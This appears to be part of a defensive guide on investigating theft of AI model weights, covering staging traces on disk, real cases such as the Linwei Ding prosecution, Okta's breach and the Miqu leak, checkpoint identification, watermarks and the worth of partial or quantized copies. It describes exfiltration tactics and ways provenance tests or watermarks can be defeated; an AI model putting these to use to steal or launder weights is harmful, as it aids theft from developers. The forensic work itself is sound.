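In the invented example, one machine read 312 of the 16-bit checkpoint's 400 shards over several nights. The machine has a 4 TB disk and normally uses 0.40 TB of it. It was still running when the responders found it. The monitoring system recorded the machine's disk use every five minutes throughout the 45-day exposure window.

| Day of the exposure window (invented example) | Used space at the end | What probably happened |
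|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.40 TB | Normal use |
| 16–19 | 1.96 TB | 78 shards arrived each night |
| 20 | 1.96 TB, after a peak of 3.52 TB | Someone packed the shards, then deleted the originals |
| 21–45 | 0.96 TB | Someone deleted 40 GB of archive parts a day |

The copied files took up 1.96 − 0.40 = 1.56 TB, exactly the size of the 312 shards. Using the peak instead would give 3.12 TB, more than the whole checkpoint. The match with the storage logs is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it holds for each of the four nights. The account's 18 repeated reads did not increase the total size of the copies because the new copies replaced the old ones.

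The responders find 28 archive parts of 20 GB each, numbered 51 to 78. Ignoring the archive's small headers, the complete set was 78 × 20 GB = 1.56 TB, the same size as the shards. The program therefore packed the shards without making them smaller. This supports the assumption of no compression used to calculate the router limit of about 1.02 TB of file data over the same 30 days.

Parts 1 to 50 are missing. They held 1.00 TB, equal to 200 shards or half the checkpoint, which would just fit within the routers' limit. The remaining 0.56 TB was still on the disk when the intruder lost access. The intruder probably sent two parts a day and deleted each one afterwards.

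But deleting a file doesn't prove that anyone sent it. The investigator should check whether the machine's outbound traffic rose by about 40 GB on each of those days. If it didn't, the deleted parts probably never left over the network. If it did, the flow records may show whether they went to the internet or to another internal machine. The surviving parts are password-protected, so the investigator can't yet confirm from their contents that they came from the checkpoint, though their sizes and dates link them to it.

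The disk graph also shows that the machine's disk use didn't change in the first 15 days, when the cloud bill shows 0.6 TB leaving, so nobody staged that data there. It may have come from another machine, or passed through this one without being saved to disk.

### Deleted files, file times and transfer tools

When someone deletes a file, its name and size may remain in the file system's records for a while. The contents are harder to recover from a solid-state drive, because the operating system regularly sends the drive a list of free space, which the drive then erases. But if a program still has the deleted file open, Linux doesn't free the space until the program closes it, so the disk's used space is larger than its visible files account for. Responders can copy such a file if they act before the machine restarts.

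File times are most useful when the checkpoint was already on the machine for a legitimate reason, because the object store doesn't record copies made from a local disk. The shards' access times may show that a program read them when no job was running. A backup or virus scan would also change these times, but it would normally read other files on the disk too.

Access times don't record every read. By default, Linux may not update a file's access time more than once in 24 hours if the file hasn't changed, and many administrators turn the updates off to reduce disk writes. Responders can also overwrite access times by opening files, so they should examine a read-only copy of the disk. Creation times are more dependable for the staged copies. Modification times can mislead because some transfer programs give the copy the original file's modification time, which may be months before the intrusion.

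A transfer tool's settings can show where data was meant to go. For example, rclone, a popular program for copying files to cloud storage, keeps a file listing its configured destinations, often with the keys for each account. This file doesn't prove that any data arrived, but investigators can look for the account in other logs, and law enforcement can ask the storage provider what the account contains. A history of typed commands may also name the files, although it often lacks times.

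Security software that reports each program to a central server as it starts gives a better record, which remains available even if the machine is lost. MITRE ATT&CK recommends watching for programs such as 7-Zip and WinRAR, commands such as tar, and new files with the headers of compressed or encrypted formats. For cloud machines, it also recommends watching for expansions of virtual disks and copies to buckets or attached volumes. The size of a new volume limits how much it could hold at one time, but an intruder could fill it more than once.

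### Removable drives

When someone connects a drive, the machine usually records the drive's model, serial number and time of connection, and Linux also logs the drive's capacity. Windows can keep some of these details for years, but Linux logs often last only weeks.

A connection event doesn't show that anyone copied a file. It does allow an upper limit:

most that could be copied = the smaller of the drive's free space and write speed × time connected

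A drive that writes at 400 MB/s and stays connected for 30 minutes can take at most 0.72 TB, or 36% of the 16-bit checkpoint. Copying all of it would take 83 minutes. The disk's read counters can lower the limit. Records of who entered the room may show who connected the drive.

### Staging at a defence contractor, 2021

*Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), an advisory by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the NSA, describes staging in unusual detail. CISA investigated a defence contractor's network from November 2021 to January 2022 and concluded that several groups had probably broken in. The earliest known access was in mid-January 2021.

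Over three days in February 2021, intruders explored the network and collected contract documents from shared drives. They packed the files with WinRAR and split them into parts of about 3 MB in a folder on the company's email server. They renamed the program VMware.exe, so a search for WinRAR by name could have missed it. On the third day, they ran a command to delete files ending in .rar.

Investigators could still identify the staging commands after the deletion. One had written the names and sizes of files on a shared drive to a text file in a temporary folder. If investigators recover such a list, they can add up the sizes to see how much data the intruder had found, but not how much the intruder took. The advisory doesn't give the number of archive parts or their total size, so readers can't calculate how much data the intruder took.

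CISA classified the folder on the email server as remote staging because the intruders had gathered the files from other machines. The receiving server may therefore hold the clearest traces, even if it had never stored anything sensitive before. From late July to mid-October 2021, the intruders used a custom program to upload the remaining sensitive files to a Microsoft OneDrive folder. The advisory reports that they scheduled transfers to blend in with normal traffic.

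Small parts would be less practical for model weights. Splitting a 2 TB checkpoint into 3 MB parts would create about 667,000 files, which would be easy to notice in a count of files on the disk.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the documents covered Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and custom network hardware. The indictment doesn't allege that he took model weights.

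The indictment says that Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 and included more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government later counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. At an assumed 100 KB a page, that is 1.4 GB, less than a third of one shard in the invented example, so a graph of the laptop's disk use would hardly have changed.

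At first, Google noticed only a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account in December 2023 while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

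Google could do this because it logged employees' file transfers and still had records from 19 months earlier. Badge records alone would have placed Ding in the office on three days when he was in China, but Google's investigators also checked the entrance cameras and saw another employee scanning his badge.

Google's security staff collected the company laptop on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched Ding's home two days later. On 13 January the FBI searched both cloud accounts under a warrant and found more than 1,000 of the files in the first one. This was direct evidence that the files had reached an account outside Google's control, so investigators didn't need to infer it from traffic volumes.

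Prosecutors also said that Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. If so, he made another copy after signing the statement. Google's network logs would not necessarily show a transfer between a personal account and a personal computer, so an employer's logs may record only the first copy.

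A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge did find enough evidence for the theft convictions. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison.

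The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (20 October 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

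## Working out which checkpoint was copied

A large developer may have hundreds of checkpoints, many of them the same size. An intruder may have taken the newest model, an old one the company has already published, or a failed experiment, and the damage would be very different in each case. Investigators identify the checkpoint by comparing the traces of the theft with a list of everything the intruder could have copied.

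### The checkpoint inventory

The list needs an entry for every copy of every checkpoint, including deleted copies. Each entry should give the location, the file names, the number of shards, the exact size and hash of each shard, and the dates when the copy existed.

Checkpoint inventories are often incomplete because software makes many of the copies automatically. A training run that saves a 12 TB checkpoint every 1,000 steps writes 100 checkpoints, totaling 1.2 PB, over 100,000 steps, so the training software may keep only the last few. Quantizing or converting a model creates further copies, often in an engineer's own folder. If a storage bucket keeps old file versions, a deleted checkpoint may still be there but not appear in the normal file listing. Customers and outside testers may also have copies.

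Investigators can fill many of the gaps afterwards. Training software usually logs each save, object stores can log writes and deletions, and backups have their own file lists. Investigators can also search every machine for very large files. Many models use the safetensors format, in which each file begins with a list of its tensors and their shapes, so a renamed shard can be recognised by reading the start of the file.

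### Names, hashes, sizes and dates

The strongest clue is an object name in a data-access log, because it identifies the file that the object store sent. The name can still be misleading if the training software reuses names, for example by saving every checkpoint as "latest" and overwriting the previous one. S3's server access logs include a version only if the request specified one. Otherwise the investigator has to compare the time of the read with the times of the writes.

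A cryptographic hash is the next best clue. If a file on a suspect machine has the same SHA-256 hash as a shard in the inventory, the two files are identical for all practical purposes, whatever their names. A mismatch doesn't rule out a copy, because changing a single bit changes the hash. The file may contain the same model after someone split it differently, converted it or trained it further. Hashing each tensor as well as each file allows a match even when the model was split differently.

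The object store's own fingerprints are not always hashes of the whole file. For a large file, S3's fingerprint, called an ETag, usually depends on the size of the pieces in which the client uploaded it, so two copies of the same shard can have different ETags. A developer that recorded only ETags may have to read and hash the whole checkpoint.

Shard sizes can identify the model and the format, but usually not the point in training when the checkpoint was saved. Checkpoints from one run normally contain tensors of the same sizes, so their shard sizes match too. In the invented example, even the format could be unclear. If the 1 TB serving copy is also split into 5 GB shards, a list of 200 such files could be the whole serving copy or half of the 16-bit checkpoint.

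Total volume is even weaker evidence, since many combinations of files can add up to the same number. Dates can rule out many candidates, though they cannot identify a checkpoint by themselves. Suppose a training run saves one checkpoint a day and keeps the latest five. Over the 45-day exposure window, the intruder could have copied any of 49 checkpoints, all the same size. If investigators can show that the copying happened on day 18, only about five candidates remain.

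### What the 1.6 TB could be

In the invented example, the cloud bill shows about 1.6 TB of outbound data above the normal level. Based on volume alone, this could be 80% of the 16-bit checkpoint, the whole 8-bit serving copy plus 0.6 TB of other data, or 13% of the 12 TB training checkpoint. Each explanation also fits 1.4 TB or 1.8 TB, so a more precise figure within the bill's margin of error wouldn't distinguish between them.

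The object names in the storage log show that all 312 shards listed there belong to the 16-bit checkpoint. The missing archive parts held 200 of those shards. If the machine's outbound traffic shows that those parts left, the 1.0 TB on the bill for the last 30 days was half of the 16-bit checkpoint. Without the object names, the serving copy would explain that figure equally well, since it is also 1 TB.

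The other 0.6 TB left in the first 15 days, before any logged read of those shards. It could be 30% of the 16-bit checkpoint, 60% of the serving copy or 5% of the training checkpoint, if it came from a model at all. The intruder has 80% of the 16-bit checkpoint only if the 0.6 TB consists of 120 other shards from a copy without read logs. Dates might narrow this down. For instance, if the developer made the serving copy on day 20, the 0.6 TB cannot have come from it.

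Packing and encrypting the files removes some clues and leaves others:

| Clue | After packing into an archive | After encryption | After conversion to another precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names in the storage log | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| File hashes | Match again after unpacking | Useless without the key | No longer match |
| Shard sizes | The archive may list them | Almost the same if each file is separate | Different, but predictable |
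| Total volume | Almost the same without compression | Almost the same | Different, but predictable |
| Dates | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The storage log is valuable because the object store wrote it before the intruder packed anything. Investigators can't hash the contents of the password-protected archive parts, but they may be able to read the file names, which some archive formats leave unencrypted. If so, the 28 surviving parts should list 112 names, since each 20 GB part holds four shards. The other 200 names in the storage log would belong to the shards in the missing parts.

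If the training bucket had no read logs and the archive hid its file names, investigators would have only the volume and the dates, and they would have to report all three candidates.

### Okta, 2023

Okta, whose software manages logins for other businesses, used a mismatch in file size to correct its account of a break-in. An intruder had used stolen credentials to get into its customer support system. Okta (2023) admitted that it failed to identify the intruder's downloads in its logs for 14 days while investigating. Its staff were searching for the event logged when a user opens a file through a support case, but the intruder had gone directly to the Files tab, which generates a different event. On 13 October BeyondTrust, an Okta customer, supplied an internet address linked to the intruder, which gave the investigators something else to search for.

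Okta at first said that the intruder had accessed files for roughly 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, according to Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). In November, Okta reviewed its analysis by rerunning the intruder's reports and comparing the results with the logs. One report, which the intruder had downloaded on 28 September, was larger than Okta's version.

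Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains the difference. The intruder had run the standard report without its filters. When Okta's staff removed the filters, their file was considerably larger and more closely matched the logged size. It listed the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, which meant nearly all customers were affected. Okta reported that the investigation firm Stroz Friedberg later found no further malicious activity.

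Investigators can make the same comparison with a checkpoint, and should expect a closer match because a finished checkpoint's files stay the same, while a report on users may change between two runs. If the inventory lists a shard at 5,000,000,000 bytes and the log shows a complete read of 5,000,000,512 bytes, those are two different files, and the inventory is missing one of them.

### Comparing the weights of a model found elsewhere

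Sometimes a suspicious model appears on a download site, or the police find one on a seized disk. If the hashes match the inventory, the identification is finished. If someone has quantized the model, investigators can quantize each candidate with common programs and look for an exact match. If someone has trained it further, they can measure its distance from each candidate:

distance = √Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)²

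Here a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the values of the same weight in the two models. The nearest candidate is the likely source, unless several are almost equally close. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) similarly used weight distances to reconstruct family trees of models, linking the closest pairs as parent and child.

A statistical test makes a small distance easier to interpret. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents one that checks whether two models started from the same random weights. The test relies on the order of the hidden units within each layer. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, but ordinary training leaves each unit where it started.

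The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. For each layer, the rank correlation between the paired units' positions gives a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this closely. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

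Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 models with the same architecture, or 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values near zero, including pairs in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The tests gave no false alarm for two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

The test also distinguishes copied weights from imitation. If a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model, the two models still started from different weights, so the test treats them as independent. A very low p-value is therefore evidence that somebody used the developer's actual weights.

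Rearranging the hidden units can defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that compares two sets of connections within each layer, which any rearrangement should affect in the same way. This version still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. Its output isn't a guaranteed p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs of models. *SELF* (2025) is also designed to withstand rearrangement, using mathematical properties of the weight matrices. It detected relatives of Meta's Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning and after pruning, which removes part of a network. It also identified the source models of a merged model.

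The bigger limitation for an investigator is that the test can confirm that a model came from a particular training run but can't identify which checkpoint it came from. All checkpoints from one run have the same starting weights, so the test would give a tiny p-value for every one of them.

Some newer methods can distinguish more closely related models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) calculated one number for each weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It then measured how closely the pattern of these numbers across layers matched between two models. On more than 110 pairs, this method distinguished among pairs of independently trained models, pairs of different-sized models from one series, and pairs derived from the same base.

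Older methods had trouble telling the first two groups apart. One was *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which compares how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer. But all the methods gave high scores to models with the same base, the relationship that matters most after a theft. Chen and colleagues propose a second measure that is more useful for choosing among a developer's own models. It compares the main directions of the weight matrices, and could distinguish versions of one base model that differed in post-training method or amount of data. Checkpoints saved a day apart may be much harder to distinguish.

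Proving that two models are related doesn't prove theft either. Both companies may have started from the same public model, and some tests can't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that existing tests based only on a model's outputs can't show the order, while the 2024 weight-distance method can but needs both models' weights. The developer's inventory usually settles the order because it shows when each checkpoint was saved.

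### Identifying a model from its answers

If the suspected copy runs behind someone else's website, investigators can only send it questions. But the developer, unlike outsiders, knows the order in which its model saw the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this order. Developers normally shuffle the training texts, and a model tends to remember the ones it saw later slightly better.

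The investigator measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a large sample of training texts, then correlates those probabilities with the order in which the texts were used in training. An unrelated model wasn't trained on the texts in that order, so the correlation should be close to zero. Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model, so subtracting the results of an unrelated reference model makes the test more sensitive. In the experiments, this reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

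The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts to detect it. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. In three of those six, the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. The test works best when the service reveals the probability of each token, but it can also use probabilities estimated from ordinary answers.

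The test can even tell similar training runs apart. According to its documentation, the widely used research model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the test found strong evidence (p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>) that it was trained on the version with duplicates. The method might also help to date a stolen checkpoint, because a checkpoint can't have memorized texts that first appeared in the training run after it was saved.

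Sometimes investigators can't query the suspect model and have only text it produced. The developer can repeat the last part of the original model's training with the data in a different order, and check whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter model, and two retrained versions for comparison, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a median p-value of 0.0014, although the results varied widely. Repeating even 1% of a frontier model's training could be very expensive.

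Other tests compare answers without using the training order. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to the suspect and its possible parent, then checks whether they agree more often than the suspect agrees with the most similar unrelated model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to many candidates. It repeatedly picks out the closest candidate and tests whether any candidates are unusually close to the suspect. It returns a set of likely sources, which suits a developer with dozens of similar checkpoints better than a single choice.

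Similar answers can be misleading, however. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data could behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Zhu and colleagues found an example among Meta's models. Meta developed CodeLlama from Llama 2 and trained the original Llama separately from scratch, but the original Llama's outputs were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

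A service's settings can also change its answers. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, looked more closely at four services whose answers did not match the model they advertised. It concluded that one was offering Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, because the answers, the model's statements about its identity and the way it divided text into tokens all agreed. For Kimi K2.5, a different configuration of the advertised model could explain the mismatch. In another case, the evidence suggested that the service was not running the advertised model but did not show which model it was running.

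### Marking each copy

None of these tests can tell identical copies apart. In the invented example, the training bucket and the inference region hold the same 16-bit checkpoint with the same hashes, so a stolen file would match both. A per-copy watermark solves this by hiding a different message in each copy's weights. The developer has to add the watermarks before the theft and list separate hashes for each copy in the inventory, because the copies' weights then differ slightly.

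Brown and colleagues tested a watermark intended for this purpose in January 2026. They encoded a 128-bit message giving the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server, with extra bits that allow a decoder to correct errors. They then spread the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer by making a tiny change to each. The size of the change was

6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million weights, each change is only 0.6% of σ. Added together, the changes come to 6σ√R, which is six times the typical random sum of that many ordinary weights. Someone who knows which weights to read, and the pattern of the changes, can therefore recover a signal that is too small to see in any single weight.

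To protect the message, Brown and colleagues chose changes that fine-tuning was unlikely to disturb. After they fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the message without error. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU.

The fine-tuning was light, and the experiments did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A thief might also continue training for billions of tokens or compress the weights heavily, and either could damage the message more. If the message survives, it identifies which copy was taken but not how. The developer can then focus on the logs from the location where that copy was kept, and on the period after the copy was marked.

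Several research groups have designed watermarks for companies that give a model to many customers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) argues that proving who owns a leaked model isn't enough, because it doesn't show which customer leaked it. Its method adds small components that stay inactive in normal use and respond to a secret prompt. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to conceal the marks from customers who compare their copies to find them. *SEAL* (2025) can store up to 1,024 bits, which the owner reads from the model's internal response to certain facts.

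A developer can also put a canary, or hidden alarm, in a model file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes adding a short piece of code that looks up a unique internet address when someone loads the model. The developer records where it stored the file with each address, so an alert shows which copy was loaded. This works only with file formats that can run code, such as Python's Pickle, and NVIDIA recommends safer formats that can't, such as safetensors. The canary also can't send an alert if the machine that loads the file has no internet access, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nobody took the file.

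### The Miqu leak, 2024

In January 2024 a link to an unknown model called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. Users found that it matched or beat Mixtral on most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mixtral was the strongest model the French company Mistral had published. Some users suspected that Mistral had made Miqu, and some wondered whether the company had leaked it on purpose.

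VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported the definitive identification, which came from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. He said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 so it could start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led the company to the customer.

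Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The p-value was about 10<sup>−308</sup>, the limit of what their software could represent, even though the leaked copy was quantized. Two other models of the same architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54, as expected for unrelated models. The test confirmed that Miqu came from Llama 2, but it could not alone have shown that Miqu was Mistral's, because anyone could have trained a model from Llama 2. To show that, an investigator would have needed Mistral's own weights or the key to its watermark.

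## What an incomplete or reduced copy is worth

The leaked Miqu file performed well even though it was a quantized copy, which stores a rounded value for every weight. The intruder in the invented example, who read 78% of a checkpoint's shards, had exact values for most of the weights and nothing for the rest. That partial copy can be several times larger than a quantized one and still fail to produce a sensible sentence.

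A copy's value isn't proportional to the number of bytes it contains, so to judge what a thief gained, investigators need to know which parts are missing, how precisely the copy stores the rest, and how much it would cost to repair the damage.

### What the missing files held

A language model uses a table called the embeddings to convert each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before, and a final output matrix turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers also have a router, a small matrix that determines which experts process the token.

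Experts take up most of the space in a mixture-of-experts model. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for 116 of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other 5% includes the embeddings and the routers, which the model uses for every token. A copy missing a few gigabytes of that 5% could be less useful than one missing a much larger volume of experts.

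The effect of the 88 missing shards depends on how the software divided the model into files. If the invented model has 80 equal layers, each layer fills five shards, ignoring the embeddings.

| How the files divide the model (invented example) | What 312 of the 400 shards contain |
|---|---|
| In layer order, with the last 88 shards missing | 62 complete layers, part of another, and nothing of the last 17 |
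| In layer order, with 88 shards missing at random | About 23 complete layers, with most of the others lacking one or two of their five shards |
| Each file holds a slice of every layer | No complete layer, because every layer lacks 22% of its weights |

The second row follows from the chance that all five shards of a layer survive, which is about 0.78<sup>5</sup>, or 29%. The third layout can occur in checkpoints saved during training.

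The checkpoint's index shows which layout applies. Investigators can compare it with the storage log to list the tensors the intruder never read. They should make the same comparison for the shards that probably left the network, which in the example are the 200 shards in the missing archive parts, only half of the checkpoint.

The developer also still has the complete model, so it can delete the same shards from a spare copy and test what remains. That test is more reliable than any comparison with published research.

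### Missing layers

Researchers often prune models, deliberately removing parts to make them cheaper to run. Their experiments are the best public evidence of what an incomplete copy can do.

Work from 2024 suggested that many layers were dispensable. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that several teams had removed whole layers with little loss on multiple-choice tests, often with little or no retraining. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that earlier methods could remove up to 20–30% of layers with marginal losses on similar measures.

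Removing layers harmed written reasoning much more than multiple-choice performance. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and retrained them on answers written by the complete models. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required written answers.

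They then made the repair easier by retraining on the same kind of problem as the test, school mathematics from the GSM8K collection. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% for the complete model. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the complete model. In separate tests, removing a single layer sometimes damaged a model's ability to do simple arithmetic or match brackets in code.

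Much longer retraining may not fix this. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion more tokens. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its baseline. They treat this result as only suggestive because the model's makers used different data and methods.

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* found that pruning also severely disrupted the improvement two reasoning models normally get from writing more intermediate steps. The effect also depends on which layers are missing. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) links shallow layers mainly to retrieval, and middle and deep layers to reasoning and generation.

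If the invented files are in layer order and the last 88 are missing, the closest experiment is by Shrestha and colleagues, who removed layers from the end of a model. A thief could probably repair such a copy well enough to answer multiple-choice questions, but it would reason much worse than the original. The copy might also lack the output matrix, which pruning leaves in place, or the layer that carried a watermark. All these experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about one with a trillion parameters.

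### Missing experts

Mixture-of-experts models can lose a larger share of their weights if someone chooses carefully what to remove. *REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced REAP, a method that removes the experts contributing least to each layer's output. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) compared REAP with several alternatives, including random removal. The table gives its results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for models that kept 96 of the 128 experts (75%) in each layer.

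| Model | All 128 experts | 96 chosen by REAP | 96 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.6% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.7% | 64.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65.3% | 64.2% | 22.4% |

The models lost at most two percentage points when the researchers chose carefully which experts to remove, but the two Qwen models solved nothing when the choice was random. GLM-4.5-Air may have done better under random pruning because its layers have an additional expert that processes every token, which the researchers left in place. They did not retrain the randomly pruned models, so the zeros show how a copy performs before anyone tries to repair it.

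A few experts matter far more than the rest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies ten of them among the 15,677 experts of DeepSeek-R1. Removing those ten cut the model's average score on five difficult tests from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing ten others at random left it at 75.5. If a thief's copy were missing a random 22% of the experts, the chance that it still had all ten would be 0.78<sup>10</sup>, or 8%. A developer can locate such experts in its own model and check whether the shards containing them were copied.

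Careful removal also lowers scores once enough experts are gone. Tseng and colleagues removed experts from Qwen3.5-35B without retraining it. The average score on eight tests was 48.9 for the complete model, 48.5 with a quarter of the experts gone and 42.9 with half gone. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) similarly found that a model could lose about half its experts and match its original performance, but scores fell faster beyond that point.

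An average score can hide large losses in particular abilities. When Tseng and colleagues removed half the experts, using programming examples to choose which ones, the reduced model scored 94% on GSM8K, slightly above the complete model's 92%. But its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65% to 30%. A developer assessing a partial copy should therefore test the abilities that would worry it most, such as finding software vulnerabilities, instead of relying on one general score.

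These methods choose which experts to keep by running sample text through the complete model. An intruder who copied whole shards in file order did not select experts at all, so the results for random pruning are a better guide to that copy than the REAP results, at least if the file layout spreads the missing weights across every layer.

The pattern of gaps can help investigators tell an interrupted copy from a deliberately pruned one. An interrupted copy usually stops at some point in the file list, while a pruned copy would contain selected experts from every layer. Making a pruned copy inside the developer's network would probably require someone to run the model and write new files, and investigators can look for both activities in job records and disk histories.

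### Lower precision

Quantization slightly damages every weight, but it harms a model much less than missing parts do. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports results for Mixtral 8x7B at several precisions. The last column applies the same reduction to the invented 2 TB checkpoint.

| Bits per expert weight | Size | Average score on eight tests | Equivalent size (invented example) |
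|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 72.7 | 2 TB |
| 3 | 19.3 GB | 70.9 | 0.40 TB |
| 2.5 on average, varied by expert | 16.1 GB | 68.4 | 0.33 TB |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 58.7 | 0.27 TB |

At 3 bits, the model was a fifth of its original size and lost less than two points. At a uniform 2 bits, the loss was large, and varying the precision by expert recovered only part of it. The tests were multiple-choice, so they may understate the damage to written reasoning, as similar tests did for missing layers.

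Some developers now consider 2 bits per weight good enough for a product. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 74 billion parameters that fits in 24 GB, about a sixth of what it would need at 16 bits. Its experts use slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and NVIDIA trained the quantized model further to recover accuracy. The paper calls the compression "lossy by design", because a large model at very low precision can outperform a smaller one that takes up the same space.

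Brown and colleagues report that a reduced copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on MMLU after further training, compared with 56.5% for the original. The copy used 1.15 bits per weight, which made it about one-fourteenth the original size.

It isn't clear how far this result extends to larger models. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much further training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink by a factor of 160. They based that figure on the difference between the original and reconstructed weights, but a small average error doesn't guarantee that the model still works, and they did not fully evaluate it.

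Even without the factor of 160, a byte count far below the file size does not clear a model. The useful comparison is with the number of parameters:

bits available per parameter = 8 × bytes that could have left / number of parameters

In the invented example, 0.6 TB of unexplained data left the network during the first 15 days. That is 30% of the size of the 16-bit checkpoint, but it is enough to store a model with 1 trillion parameters at 4.8 bits per parameter. Moonshot's published files for Kimi K3 use about 4.5 bits per parameter, so judging by volume alone, the 0.6 TB could be the whole model at lower precision.

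Other evidence can make it less likely that the intruder took a 4-bit copy. The developer had no 4-bit version, so someone would have had to read the whole model and write a smaller one. Investigators should look for complete reads of the model, processor or GPU use that no job explains, and new large files that match nothing in the inventory. For the later data, the archive parts already indicate that the intruder packed the shards without reducing them.

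### Base models, older checkpoints and optimizer state

A thief can also get a complete copy of a model whose training is unfinished, such as a base model. This is a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. It has not yet learned to follow instructions, use tools or refuse harmful requests. A thief doesn't need the refusals, and may be able to add some of the other abilities with little further training.

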